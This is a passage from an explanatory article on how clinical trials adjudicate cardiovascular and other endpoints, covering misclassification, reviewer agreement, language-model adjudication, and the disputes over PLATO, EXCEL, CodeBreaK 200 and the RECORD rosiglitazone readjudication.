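Some procedures also let an unblinded doctor influence how closely the committee examines an event. *The effect of SENATOR* is the protocol for a trial that tested prescribing software by counting harmful drug reactions. The hospital's lead investigator, who knew the patient's group, graded how likely each event was to be a drug reaction. If the grade was "unlikely" or "certain" and a liaison officer agreed, a single blinded reviewer could settle the case by also agreeing. Events with less definite grades went to two reviewers.

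Sponsor staff can create the same problem if they decide which events are serious enough to forward. Duke's charter therefore aimed to prepare every suspected event without filtering by anyone who knew, or might know, which treatment the patient received. A single clinician still screened minor reports that had no hospital records, but that clinician worked for Duke and was blinded to treatment.

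Incomplete files are harder to prevent. Duke sent the hospitals 70 requests for more information about possible heart attacks and strokes. It got no reply to 31, and for another 20 the hospital had nothing to add. The remaining 19 produced new data, which changed two decisions about heart attacks, one in each direction. These requests came years later, and requests made during a trial should produce more. But a possible heart attack will often fail to meet the definition if the file has no blood results, so if hospitals keep better records for one group, reviewers will confirm more events in that group.

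Blinding can also fail. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* tested a faster way of ruling out heart attacks. Its protocol formally blinds the committee but acknowledges that members could work out the patient's group from the medical record in most cases. Drugs can leave clues too, as beta-blockers do by slowing the pulse, which can't sensibly be removed from a heart patient's file.

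Finally, someone may choose the definitions after seeing the results. RECORD's original rules counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular. Suppose a trial has 60 known cardiovascular deaths in each group, plus 20 unexplained deaths on the drug and 8 on control. If the unexplained deaths count, the totals are 80 and 68, a ratio of 1.18. If they don't, the ratio is 1. Either rule is defensible, so anyone who chooses between them after seeing these figures is also deciding whether the drug appears to increase cardiovascular deaths.

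### What misclassification does to the result

Two error rates determine the risk that a trial observes. Sensitivity is the share of true events that it counts, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without an event whom it wrongly counts as having one. If the true risk is *p*, then:

observed risk = sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a drug raises the true risk of a heart attack from 4% to 6%, a ratio of 1.5.

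| Errors | Observed risk on drug | Observed risk on control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00% | 4.00% | 1.50 |
| A fifth of events missed in both groups | 4.80% | 3.20% | 1.50 |
| 2% false positives in both groups | 7.88% | 5.92% | 1.33 |
| Both of these errors together | 6.68% | 5.12% | 1.30 |
| 70% of events caught on drug, 90% on control | 4.20% | 3.60% | 1.17 |

Missing the same share of events in both groups doesn't change the ratio between them, but it weakens the evidence. With 1,000 patients per group, true counts of 60 and 40 give a z-score of 2.0, which just reaches significance. If a fifth of the events in each group are missed, the counts fall to 48 and 32, and the z-score drops to 1.8, which is no longer significant.

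Even a low false-positive rate can distort a trial's result, because people without heart attacks greatly outnumber those with them. In a control group of 5,000 with 200 real heart attacks, a 2% false-positive rate adds 96 false ones. False events are about equally common in both groups, so they pull the ratio of the groups' heart attack rates towards 1, an effect statisticians call dilution. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) treats misclassification as a source of bias and lost power even when assessors are blind and make errors at the same rate in both groups.

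The last row of the table shows the main danger in an open-label trial, which is that some events go unreported. Reviewing only the reported events would leave the ratio at 1.17, because all of them are real and the committee never sees the missing ones.

Godolphin and colleagues simulated random errors and errors favouring one group. Using data from five stroke trials, they found that errors favouring one group could change a trial's result by affecting only about 2% to 6% of participants. Random errors had to be far more common. In a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, with a 20% event rate and a relative risk of 0.82, about 65% of events had to be misclassified to change the result.

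### Trials meant to show that a drug is no worse

In a trial meant to show that a drug works, dilution hurts the sponsor, so the sponsor has good reason to count events carefully. But dilution can help the sponsor in a noninferiority trial such as LIGHT, which only has to rule out a given amount of harm.

Suppose such a trial has 5,000 patients per group, and the upper limit of the 95% interval must be below 1.4. The drug truly raises the risk from 4% to 5%. With accurate counting there are 250 events on the drug and 200 on control, a ratio of 1.25 with an interval from 1.04 to 1.51. The drug fails, and the trial shows that it is harmful.

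Adding 2% false positives to both groups raises the counts to 345 and 296. The ratio falls to 1.17, with an interval from just under 1.00 to 1.36. The drug now passes, and the evidence of harm is no longer significant. The false events helped the drug pass because they pulled the ratio towards 1 and, as extra events always do, narrowed the interval.

Missing events equally in both groups doesn't have this effect. If the trial missed a fifth of the events in each group, the ratio would stay at 1.25 and the upper limit would rise to 1.54. A committee that strictly removes false events is therefore especially valuable in a noninferiority trial, even if it also rejects some real ones. It still has to be equally strict with both groups.

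### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who guessed would still agree on some files. Kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula for the best-known version, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*)/(1 − *Pe*)

*Po* is the share of files on which the reviewers agree, and *Pe* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

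Suppose two reviewers each confirm 70 of 100 suspected heart attacks and agree on 86 files. By chance they would both confirm 49% of the files (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so *Pe*, the total agreement expected by chance, is 0.58 and kappa is 0.67. If each had confirmed 90 files and they still agreed on 86, *Pe* would be 0.82 and kappa only 0.22. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes other definitions of chance. If chance is defined as each reviewer tossing a fair coin, *Pe* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.72 in both examples. Published kappas are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition of chance and come from similar mixtures of cases.

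The values below show the usual range. Some come from comparing two central reviewers, and others from comparing hospital doctors with central reviewers. The heart failure values come from Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, and the heart attack values from *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*. Godolphin and colleagues report the values for bleeding and cause of death, and *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports those for whether the treatment caused an adverse event.

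| Question | Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was heart failure the reason for admission? | Two central reviewers | 94% | 0.85 |
| Was the death cardiovascular? | Hospital and central | 92% | 0.83 |
| Was the bleed major? | Hospital and central | 88% | 0.74 |
| Did Covid-19 cause a heart attack? | Two central reviewers | 96% | 0.60 |
| How likely is it that the treatment caused the event? | Hospital and central | 56% | 0.31 |

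The heart attack row has the highest agreement but a fairly low kappa, because nearly all the files clearly showed no heart attack. The two reviewers agreed on only four heart attacks and disagreed about five other cases. The 0.31 is a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings on a scale as partial agreement.

Better evidence can improve agreement between assessors. In REVASCAT, a stroke trial that Godolphin and colleagues describe, hospital and central assessors rated patients' disability. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.77 when the central assessors used phone recordings and 0.92 when they used video. But a high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are right, because both may reject a real heart attack if the file lacks the crucial blood test.

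### Adjudication by language models

Since 2024 several groups have tested whether software can read the files instead. Cunningham and colleagues took a model they had developed in one American health system and used it to decide which of 4,060 hospital admissions in INVESTED, a flu vaccine trial, were for heart failure. It agreed with the committee on 87% of them (kappa 0.69). After further training on half of the trial's cases, it agreed on 93% of the rest (kappa 0.82), close to the agreement between human reviewers (94%, kappa 0.85).

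Three later tests compared the trial's hazard ratio under each method as well as the individual decisions:

- Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, trained a model on three trials and tested it on a fourth, DELIVER.
- Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini written instructions and tested it on PARADISE-MI. Another model rated how certain each answer was.
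- Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, built a model called ADAPT-CEC on one trial, adapted it with 20 suspected events per endpoint from another, EUCLID, and tested it there.

| Trial | Match with the committee | Hazard ratio, software | Hazard ratio, committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER | 83% of heart failure admissions | 0.76 | 0.77 |
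| PARADISE-MI | 86% of deaths, 76% of possible heart attacks, 84% of possible strokes | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| EUCLID | 86.4% of endpoints, 99.4% of non-endpoints | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The matching hazard ratios in EUCLID are weak evidence because the treatment had almost no effect, so equal errors in both groups would leave the ratio near 1 however many there were. DELIVER is a better test because the drug had a clear benefit that false positives could have diluted.

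All three groups also considered sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. In DELIVER, human review of the least certain 16% would have raised agreement to 91%. In EUCLID, sending 30% to reviewers raised the share of endpoints correctly classified to 95.6%. Heart attacks were harder to classify in PARADISE-MI. The system was confident about only 46% of them, so people would still have had to review more than half.

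Results were much worse in a test at Eli Lilly. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts events from patients' records, then uses GPT-4 to decide whether each death was cardiovascular. The extraction step missed 29% of the relevant events, and the final decisions were 68% accurate. Another language model graded the explanations for 100 patients and rated the timeline correct in only 31% of them. This is weak evidence because a model did the grading, but a system in another study also made errors with dates. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on transcripts of calls to patients in a Chinese heart-scan trial. It matched human readers of the transcripts on 93.7% of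 answers, but it sometimes counted an operation from before the trial as a new one.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the errors favoured either group. Overall, the model agreed with the human readers about equally often in both, at 93.4% and 93.9%. But on whether patients were taking medication, it was more likely to match the readers in one group than in the other. High overall accuracy can hide this kind of error, which biases a trial.

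Cancer researchers are trying similar methods on medical records. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that Flatiron Health used a system based on Anthropic's Claude to find cancer progression in records of 14 cancer types. The system's estimates of how long patients lived without progression were nearly identical to those from trained staff. The records came from ordinary care, so this work did not test how well the system reads scans in a trial.

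GPT-4 and o1-mini are now old models, and newer ones may well do better. Cheap, accurate software would make it practical to review every suspected event instead of only the positives. It would also give sponsors a new way to choose definitions late, by rerunning the files with different instructions until the count suited them. Members of a human committee would notice if a sponsor asked them to classify 2,000 heart attacks again. To prevent such reruns, a sponsor could fix the model version, the instructions and the rule for referring cases to people before anyone sees results by treatment group, and have an outside group run the software.

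## Whether adjudication changes trial results

Researchers can test whether adjudication matters by analysing a trial twice, once with the events hospitals reported and once with the events the committee confirmed. They usually compare the results as odds ratios. The odds of a heart attack are the number of patients who had one divided by the number who didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds on the drug divided by the odds on control. If a trial's odds ratio is 0.60 from the hospitals' reports and 0.75 from the committee's decisions, dividing the first by the second gives 0.80. A result below 1 means the drug looked better in the hospitals' reports than after adjudication.

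### Hospital reports compared with committee decisions

On average, adjudication makes almost no difference to a trial's result. The largest comparison is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) pooled 47 trials and compared the odds ratios from hospitals' reports with those from committees' decisions. The average ratio between the two was 1.00, and the interval around it was narrow enough that if committees' decisions gave an odds ratio of 0.80 for a drug, hospitals' reports would on average give one between 0.78 and 0.83.

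Reviews of single fields gave similar results:

| Field | Size | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, events that require judgment | 47 trials, 275,078 patients | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Heart disease | 10 trials, 95,038 patients | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Stroke | 15 trials, 69,560 patients | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |
| Tumour progression in open-label trials | 92 trial reports | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) |

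The heart disease figures come from *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes* (Pogue, Walter and Yusuf, 2009). One coordinating centre had run all ten trials with similar procedures, and few were open-label. For the stroke figures, Godolphin and colleagues identified 89 suitable trials but could get both sets of results for only 15, and in nine of those the hospital staff were blinded. Some trials probably appear in more than one review, so the rows are not independent evidence.

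Later analyses of single trials have found similar results. POINT tested clopidogrel plus aspirin in 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The hazard ratio was 0.76 based on hospital reports and 0.75 after adjudication. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, which reports the comparison, concludes that adjudication may add nothing useful in such trials if the blinding is good and the hospital staff are trained.

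Local and central assessment can produce similar trial results even when the assessors disagree about many patients. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports that local and central assessors gave different disability scores for 25.8% of patients in a stroke trial in nine European countries. None of the three treatments had a clear effect under either set of scores. But the odds ratio for metoclopramide was 0.73 on the local scores, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.00, and 0.84 on the central scores, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. With a result this close to statistical significance, the choice of assessors could have changed the trial's main conclusion.

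Cancer trials show a small bias in the expected direction, in favour of the drug being tested. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared hazard ratios for tumour progression based on local doctors' readings with those based on central readings. The ratio of local to central hazard ratios was 0.95, so a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 on the central reading would have one of about 0.67 on the local reading. Local and central readings of whether tumours had shrunk did not differ on average.

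These cancer results are incomplete, because only 92 of the 149 reports of trials that had used both kinds of reading for progression gave usable results from both. Funada and colleagues wrote to authors 121 times for missing details and received 15 replies, only one of which contained enough information. Companies funded 93% of the trials in the analysis, and a company that has two readings and publishes one may have picked the more favorable one. The comparison also can't detect bias that both readings share. If doctors stop scanning patients in the control group too early, as described above, the local and central results can match and both be wrong.

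### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found a large bias by comparing assessors who knew the treatment with assessors who didn't, where both had judged the same outcome in the same trial. The 21 trials with usable data covered 4,391 patients. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

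Adding up the failures in these trials, such as wounds that had not healed, shows where the bias came from:

| Assessors | Failures on the new treatment | Failures on control | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 649 | 686 | 0.95 |
| Unblinded | 421 | 563 | 0.75 |

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but much more so about patients on the new treatment. In the median trial, reclassifying only about 3% of patients would have removed the resulting bias.

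The 36% is an average over very different trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using it to correct any particular result. Most of the trials were small, with a median of 172 patients, and tested surgery or another procedure. The ratio was 0.55 in trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 in those with moderately subjective outcomes, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

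The bias depends on what the assessors expect, and they don't always expect the new treatment to do better. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) pooled seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). In four other trials, all of an eye infection, the new treatment was a pill and the control was the same drug given into a vein. The bias in these trials seemed to favour the control, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), perhaps because doctors trusted the infusion more. Pooling all 11 trials gave a ratio of 0.88, with an interval that included 1. The 27% estimate of bias therefore depends on analysing the eye trials separately, which is reasonable but easier to justify after seeing the results.

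Adding newer trials has not changed the direction of the result. Across 43 trials published up to 2024, with 7,055 patients, the ratio was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92).

Comparisons between trials give less consistent results. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses that each contained both blinded and unblinded trials, and found no average difference between the two. But a blinded trial may also be larger, better funded or have stricter enrolment criteria, and any of these could hide the effect of blinding. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patients avoids this problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them.

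### How both findings can be true

The Cochrane review and the observer-bias studies mostly examined different situations. In 35 of the 47 Cochrane trials, the hospital staff were blinded, so a second blinded opinion had no bias to remove.

Even severe bias in a few trials would barely change the pooled ratio. Suppose that open-label trials with subjective endpoints carried 5% of the weight in the Cochrane review and had a ratio of 0.64, while every other trial had a ratio of exactly 1. The pooled ratio would be 0.98, well inside the review's reported interval. The review's average therefore offers little reassurance to a sponsor planning an open-label trial of a treatment for back pain.

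The endpoints also differed. Diagnosing a heart attack or stroke takes some judgment, but doctors have blood tests, scans and written definitions to guide them. Many of the outcomes in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials depended more on judgment, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a wound had healed.

The blinded assessors in the observer-bias studies usually examined every patient, but an adjudication committee may see only the events that an unblinded doctor reported. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such committees out of their review partly for this reason.

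The Cochrane review provides weak evidence that this selection matters. In ten trials, unblinded hospital staff chose the events for the committee, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). In two others, the committee received events identified independently of those staff, and the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). A statistical test found that the ratio varied with how the events were selected (P = 0.03), but two trials are far too few to establish the size of the effect. The ratio of 1.11 is also odd, because it suggests that the hospitals' reports were slightly less favourable to the new treatment than the committees' decisions.

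### PLATO

The averages also don't rule out that adjudication matters in some blinded trials. PLATO, a double-blind trial, compared AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with clopidogrel, an older drug, in 18,624 patients in 43 countries. Over 12 months, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes, according to The BMJ.

The committee counted more heart attacks than the hospitals had reported, and most of the additional ones were on clopidogrel:

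| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by hospitals | 580 | 618 | 1.1 |
| Counted by the committee | 610 | 689 | 2.2 |

The difference in heart attacks was significant only after adjudication. Victor Serebruany, a cardiologist and the trial's most persistent critic, argues that adjudication inflated the drug's benefit. The trial's investigators reply that both counts favour ticagrelor. The change could also be innocent, because a committee that searches the records for missed heart attacks will find fewer among patients taking a drug that prevents them.

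A reader can't tell from the totals whether the imbalance was larger than chance would produce, because the committee rejected some reported heart attacks and added others, and the totals show only the net change. To judge that, the reader would need to know how many were rejected and how many were added in each group.

Adjudication of heart attacks can't account for the whole result. The primary endpoint occurred in 864 patients on ticagrelor and 1,014 on clopidogrel. The committee widened the gap in heart attacks by 41, and removing 41 events from the clopidogrel group would still leave a z of about 2.5. Deaths from any cause, which don't depend on a committee's opinion, numbered 399 on ticagrelor and 506 on clopidogrel.

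That defence assumes that the underlying records are sound, which is now also in dispute. In December 2024 The BMJ published an investigation by its senior editor Peter Doshi, who had obtained primary trial records and unpublished data through a freedom of information request. BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial* describes problems in how the trial's data were reported. The FDA had rejected the company's first application after American patients in the trial did worse on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel. The company attributed the American result to higher doses of aspirin.

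AstraZeneca told Serebruany it had looked into his concerns about the methods and found nothing, according to DocCheck's *Ticagrelor zu gut um wahr zu sein*. The US Department of Justice also investigated PLATO and closed the case in 2014 without action. Neither response gives outsiders the case-by-case record they would need to check the adjudication. In 2025 The BMJ reported inaccuracies in two smaller ticagrelor studies, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta*. Those studies measured the drug's effect on platelets, so they have little bearing on how PLATO's committee counted heart attacks.

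### EXCEL

The argument over EXCEL was about the definition the committee applied. The trial, funded by the stent maker Abbott, assigned 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery to stents or bypass surgery. Its endpoint was death, stroke or heart attack.

Both procedures damage some heart muscle and release enzymes into the blood, so someone has to decide how much damage counts as a heart attack. EXCEL's protocol used the same enzyme thresholds for both procedures and counted a large enough rise by itself. The Third Universal Definition, which cardiology societies had agreed on, also required other evidence, such as changes on an ECG. The choice reversed the result for heart attacks around the time of the procedure:

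| Definition | Stents | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Third Universal Definition | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Switching from one definition to the other changes the comparison by about 4.3 percentage points. At three years, EXCEL had to show that stents were no more than 4.2 points worse than surgery on the whole endpoint, and the upper confidence limit was 4.0. The switch would move the whole endpoint by less than 4.3 points, because some of the affected patients later died or had a stroke and would count anyway. But the trial passed by so little that the choice of definition could have decided the result.

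The dispute became public in December 2019, when the BBC reported leaked figures showing far more heart attacks with stents under the universal definition. David Taggart, the surgeon who had chaired the trial's surgical committee, had already removed his name from the five-year paper. Europe's main association of heart surgeons withdrew its support for the treatment guidelines on this disease.

The investigators answered that they had chosen their definition before the trial, that it treated both procedures alike, and that heart attacks that met it predicted later cardiovascular deaths after either procedure. These are good reasons for the choice, but they don't excuse the investigators' delay in publishing the alternative figures they had planned to report. Blinding adjudicators would not have helped, because even impartial reviewers would have produced either row of the table, depending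 on which definition they were told to use.

### CodeBreaK 200

CodeBreaK 200 shows how an open-label design can undermine a blinded reading. The trial compared Amgen's sotorasib with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy, in 345 people with a genetically defined type of lung cancer. On the blinded central reading of the scans, the median time to progression or death was 5.6 months on sotorasib and 4.5 months on docetaxel, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 (0.51 to 0.86). Survival was no different (hazard ratio 1.01).

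FDA reviewers doubted that the central result was reliable. Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 never took it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. Patients who leave because they didn't get the new drug may differ from those who stay, and the central readers have no later scans of the patients who left. The reviewers also suspected that local doctors had been quicker to declare progression on docetaxel. Those doctors had a motive to do so, because patients whose cancer progressed on docetaxel could switch to sotorasib. The difference between the medians was about five weeks, which is shorter than the six weeks between scans.

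Amgen reanalysed the data under various assumptions about the missing patients and argued that the results consistently favoured its drug, sotorasib. Tumours had also shrunk in 28% of patients on sotorasib and 13% on docetaxel. In October 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that the progression result could not be reliably interpreted. The agency declined to give the drug full approval that December and required another trial, but left the earlier conditional approval in place.

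Sotorasib may still delay progression despite the vote, because it would take considerable bias to produce a hazard ratio of 0.66 if the drug had no effect. But image readers blinded to treatment can't determine what scans of the missing patients would have shown.

### Is it worth the money?

Granger and colleagues (2008) argued in *Do we need to adjudicate major clinical events?* that nobody had shown adjudication to improve the measurement of treatment effects, and that many large, simple trials probably used too much of it. Pogue and colleagues came to a similar view a year later. Godolphin and colleagues estimated that adjudication in nine stroke trials cost about £2,300 on average for each decision it changed. These changes were usually spread evenly between the groups, so they seldom altered a trial's conclusion.

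Defenders of adjudication reply that changed decisions are the wrong measure, because hospital staff may classify events more carefully when they know that specialists will check them. If so, a committee could improve a trial without changing any decisions. The comparisons can't detect this effect, because all the hospitals in them knew that a committee would review their reports. A proper test would tell a random half of a trial's hospitals that nobody would check their classifications, and have a committee secretly check both halves. None of these reviews reports such a test, so this effect remains plausible but unmeasured.

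A committee can also find hospitals that report events inaccurately while there is still time to retrain their staff. Removing false events also gives a better estimate of how common an event is, even when the ratio between the groups stays the same. If hospitals report 100 strokes among untreated patients and only 80 are real, a drug that prevents a quarter of strokes would prevent 20 rather than 25 in a similar group. That difference matters when weighing the benefit against any bleeding the drug causes.

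Any credibility that adjudication adds is harder to value. Regulators and readers trust a blinded committee more than they trust doctors who know the treatment, and £100,000 is a small part of the cost of a large company trial. The sum matters more to a publicly funded trial, which might otherwise spend it on enrolling more patients. Adjudication doesn't always increase trust, as the argument over PLATO shows.

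Adjudication is most worth its cost when the people reporting events know the treatment, or can guess it from side effects, and the endpoint depends on their judgment. For open-label stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues consider adjudication more important for every outcome that matters to the conclusions, including objective ones. In a well-blinded trial, they consider it less important for the primary outcome and unnecessary for objective secondary outcomes. It is reasonable to make an exception for blinded noninferiority trials, because false events in both groups can help a harmful drug meet the noninferiority criterion.

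In an open-label trial, adjudication is worth paying for only if the committee also receives events that the unblinded doctors did not report. Otherwise, the specialists are rereading a biased selection of files. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against trying to save money by having blinded reviewers check a small sample and trusting the unblinded assessors if the results match. Such a sample is too small to detect a bias that can come from a few patients in a hundred.

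A sponsor that pays for adjudication should publish the hospitals' event counts beside the committee's, with the number of events the committee added and rejected in each group. The sponsor already has this information, and publishing it would let readers see how much the result depends on the committee.

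## The readjudication of the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone

In 2010 the FDA ordered a readjudication of RECORD, in which new reviewers would reclassify the trial's events. Alarm about rosiglitazone began in May 2007, when Nissen and a co-author reported a 43% higher risk of heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). GlaxoSmithKline's own combined analysis, which it gave to regulators in 2006, had also indicated a higher cardiac risk.

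### What RECORD tested and found

European regulators approved rosiglitazone in 2000 on condition that the company study the drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels, and RECORD was one of two trials they required. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007) report in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* that doctors at 338 centres in 23 countries enrolled people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard kinds of pill. Of the 4,447 patients in the analysis, 2,220 added rosiglitazone and 2,227 added whichever standard drug they were not yet taking.

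The trial was open-label, and its endpoint was death or hospitalization from cardiovascular causes. Rosiglitazone would be judged noninferior if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 1.20.

Two years later, Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009), in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*, reported the results after an average of 5.5 years:

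| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Control | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or admission | 321 | 323 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) |
| Heart attack | 64 | 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |
| Stroke | 46 | 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) |
| Heart failure | 61 | 29 | 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) |
| Cardiovascular death | 60 | 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) |
| Death from any cause | 136 | 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

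Rosiglitazone met the trial's criterion for noninferiority, although it doubled the rate of heart failure. Patients on the drug had more admissions for heart failure but fewer for strokes and cardiovascular procedures, so the two groups' totals were almost equal.

The heart attack result did not settle the concern raised in 2007, because the confidence interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 1.43 (the earlier estimate). Home and colleagues called this evidence inconclusive. A draft of their 2007 interim report was apparently less cautious. According to Nissen, the journal's editors told them to remove or change a claim that RECORD's heart attack results contradicted his.

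The interval was wide partly because the trial produced far fewer events than its designers had expected. They had assumed that 11% of the control group would have an event each year, but only about 2.8% of patients a year had one. Nissen pointed out that the heart attack rate, about 0.5% a year, was less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of pioglitazone, a rival drug, and suspected that RECORD had missed most heart attacks. But the pioglitazone trial enrolled people who already had vascular disease, while only about one in six of RECORD's patients had coronary disease at the start. A large gap between the two rates is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that RECORD missed events.

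### Marciniak's review of the case files

In October 2009 the FDA assigned Thomas Marciniak, one of its medical officers, to review RECORD's cardiovascular events. He could do this because the FDA requires companies to submit each patient's case report as well as the statistical summaries. One patient's file ran to 1,438 pages. Cohen (2010) reports in *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for The BMJ, that Marciniak examined 549 files, 278 from the rosiglitazone group and 271 from the control group. He chose 100 of them at random, and the rest had been involved in adjudication disputes.

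Marciniak counted 70 serious problems, and about four favoured rosiglitazone for every one that didn't. The problems included missed endpoints, poor collection of information and mistakes in handling data. Nobody had referred the possible events of eight patients, all taking rosiglitazone, to the adjudication committee.

These numbers are small for a trial of 4,447 people, but the trial also recorded few heart attacks. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks on rosiglitazone would raise the relative risk to 1.4 and make it statistically significant (p = 0.042). The count would then be 79 against 56. For that count to be correct, RECORD would have had to miss about one in five heart attacks on rosiglitazone and none on the control drugs.

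Chance is a poor explanation for a four-to-one split among 70 problems, since random errors would be that lopsided only about once in a million times. But the split could reflect bias in the review rather than in the trial. According to CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View* (2013), another FDA reviewer later objected that Marciniak appeared to have removed the treatment information from the files himself before judging them. If so, he was not blinded to which patients were assigned rosiglitazone. GlaxoSmithKline replied to Cohen that an FDA inspection had found no systemic problem that would make the data unreliable.

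Marciniak's objection to the design does not depend on his count. In RECORD, the local doctors reported deaths and hospital admissions. Staff at Quintiles, a contract research organisation, screened reports of serious adverse events for any the doctors had missed, and prepared files for the adjudication committee. The screeners and the committee were blind to treatment, but the doctors were not. A heart attack counted only if the patient was admitted to hospital or died, so a doctor who sent a patient with chest pain home could keep a real heart attack from being counted.

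Doctors who trusted rosiglitazone could have biased the result in its favour in this way. After May 2007, worried doctors could have biased it against the drug by investigating chest pain more thoroughly in patients taking it. Home and colleagues wrote that detailed inspections in some countries had not suggested biased reporting, but an inspector comparing forms with hospital records can't find events that went undiagnosed because a doctor never ordered a test.

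### Why the FDA ordered a second adjudication

In July 2010, the FDA's advisers disagreed about what to do with rosiglitazone. Ten voted to keep the drug on the market with its existing or an updated label, and another 10 wanted further limits on its use, according to BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010). Twelve voted to withdraw it, according to MDedge's later article *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

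That September, European regulators suspended sales, while the FDA kept the drug on the market under severe restrictions. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency could not rely on RECORD's results because the trial was open-label. Another official, Joshua Sharfstein, wanted the readjudication to catch events that had not been properly referred to the original committee, according to MDedge's report on the decision.

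At the same time, the FDA ended TIDE, a trial that was comparing the heart risks of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. Woodcock said that the readjudication should provide the answers the agency needed. This was optimistic, because RECORD's doctors had known which treatment each patient was getting, and reviewing the files again could not change that. But continuing TIDE would have meant giving patients a drug that 12 of the FDA's advisers had just voted to withdraw.

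### How Duke repeated the work

GlaxoSmithKline hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to do the readjudication. Duke first searched for events again, without relying on the original referrals. Its computer and manual searches identified 314 deaths, 2,101 suspected heart attacks and 496 suspected strokes. After removing duplicates and false leads, Duke sent all the deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes for review.

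Duke sent the hospitals 127 queries seeking missing information about deaths, in addition to the 70 about heart attacks and strokes described earlier. Lopes and colleagues report that 23 of the 127 brought in new information, which let reviewers assign a cause to seven deaths they had classified as unexplained. Another 61 produced nothing new, and 43 got no reply. Some research groups had disbanded, others could not get ethics approval, and some countries' rules prevented access to the records.

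A separate firm searched for patients who had lost contact with the trial, mainly to learn whether they were still alive. This added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, an increase of about 1.3%. (Duke Health's *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk* (2013) mistakenly describes the gain as 328 more patients.) Seven people died during those 328 person-years, a rate roughly twice that of the whole trial. Seven deaths are too few to establish that the missing patients were sicker, but they are a reason not to assume that these patients were like the rest.

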